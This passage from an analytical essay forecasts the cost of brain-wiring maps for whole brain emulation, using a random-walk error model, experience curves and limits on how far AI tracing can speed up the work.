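*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the opposing view, arguing that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would probably give AI developers new capabilities without producing an emulation. A commenter mostly agreed, but objected to treating all emulation research alike and made an exception for wiring maps of whole brains. The essay considers a programme that makes serious progress, while the memo considers a modest grant, so they are partly about different things. The remaining disagreement is about *F*₁, and the record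 of borrowings from neuroscience favours a low value.

### How errors grow in an extrapolation

All the forecasts that use scanning assume that past trends will continue. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this assumption on the costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a year, forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

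Their results support part of Kurzweil's argument. Many technologies get cheaper exponentially, including some unrelated to computing, and their long-term trends tend to be consistent. But the rates differ enormously. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in about 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. Their price halved every 5.1 years on average, almost the same as the 5.3-year average for the cost of mapping a neuron.

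Farmer and Lafond describe a cost as a random walk with drift:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + μ + *nₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change in *yₜ*, and *nₜ* is a random shock. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each year starts from where the last one ended, whereas in the usual straight-line fit a bad year has no effect on the next.

If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation *K*, a forecast made τ years ahead from *m* years of data has an error with variance

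*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in measuring the trend. The second grows faster because a small error in the slope is multiplied by the number of years.

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in 2025, so *m* is 39. The series is too short to measure *K*, so suppose that it is 0.2, or shocks of about 20% a year:

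| Year | Cost if the trend continues | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | $52 | $20 to $130 |
| 2050 | $3.80 | $0.31 to $47 |

By 2050, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction. At the average pace, that is 19 years early or late. If *K* were 0.4, the factor would be about 150.

With only a few maps, a forecaster can calculate a date but has no good way to tell how wrong it might be. In a random walk, the best estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last points, so adding maps in between wouldn't improve it much, but it would show the size of the shocks. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series had only 15 or 20 points, so they pooled data from many technologies. The wiring series has a handful of points, from different species, and its last cost is for an unfinished map.

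Cost may depend on how much has been mapped rather than on the date. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews alternatives to time-based forecasts, including experience curves, in which cost falls as people produce more of something. Between the 1986 worm map and the 2024 fly map, the number of neurons mapped rose from about 300 to about 140,000, or roughly nine doublings, while the cost per neuron fell 57-fold. A 36% fall with every doubling of output fits these figures as well as a halving every 6.5 years does. If the experience curve is right, maps won't get cheaper over time unless somebody pays for more of them.

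Under the random walk model, the projection of $1 per neuron by 2030 is far outside the likely range. This doesn't refute the projection, because its supporters expect software to break the trend. Farmer and Lafond's data include such breaks, which were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. But anyone who predicts a break needs evidence about the new technology, because a break can't be predicted from the old trend.

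### AI's effect on the scanning curve

AI is the most likely cause of such a break. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute much of the past fall in mapping costs to faster electron microscopes and AI-driven tracing.

AI can speed up only part of the work, however. If proofreading accounts for a share *a* of the cost and AI makes it *s* times cheaper, the whole map becomes

1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times cheaper. For a mouse brain, estimates of *a* range from about 87% to 95%. An 84-fold improvement, as Google reported for its tracing system, would then cut the total cost by a factor of 7 to 16. Even free proofreading would cut it by only 8 to 20. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps that depend on one another.

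Because cheaper maps partly reflect progress in AI, they aren't separate evidence that machine intelligence is near. If a human emulation couldn't be completed without human-level AI, the brain route would always finish after AI had arrived by another route, however fast scanning improved. Tracing neurons doesn't require AI that capable, since existing systems do it well. But the memo's author thinks that working out how neurons compute and change will require AI close to human level. If he is right, *M* also depends on AI progress, and emulation could come first only by a narrow margin, if at all. Researchers built the fruit fly model without such help, which is some evidence against his view, although the model can't learn.

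Forecasters could avoid counting AI progress twice by tracking the physical steps of scanning separately, using measures such as the volume of tissue a microscope images per dollar and the fraction lost in cutting. These steps would limit scanning even after AI had automated the rest. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes. Microscopes of this kind don't yet combine the necessary speed and resolution. Preparing the tissue would take several weeks no matter how many machines were available.
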